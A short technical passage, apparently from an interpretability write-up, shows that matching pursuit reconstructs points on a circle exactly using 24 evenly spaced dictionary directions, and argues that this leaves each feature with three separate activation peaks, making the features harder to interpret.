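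On a circle, this extra work can remove a one-layer encoder's error. With 24 evenly spaced directions and two active features, matching pursuit first picks the direction nearest to the point. The remainder is at right angles to that direction, and the dictionary contains a direction that points exactly the same way as the remainder. Two steps therefore reconstruct the circle perfectly, while the best one-layer encoder in the earlier calculation left an error of 0.0044. Two steps are also enough for any other number of evenly spaced directions divisible by four.

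But the better encoder doesn't make the representation more compact, because all 24 features are still in use, and it makes the features harder to interpret. Each feature is active on a 15-degree arc around its own direction and weakly active on two 7.5-degree arcs roughly at right angles to that direction, so a plot of its activation against position would show three separate peaks. Training with matching pursuit from the start might change the dictionary, but reconstruction error alone wouldn't favour four directions over 24.
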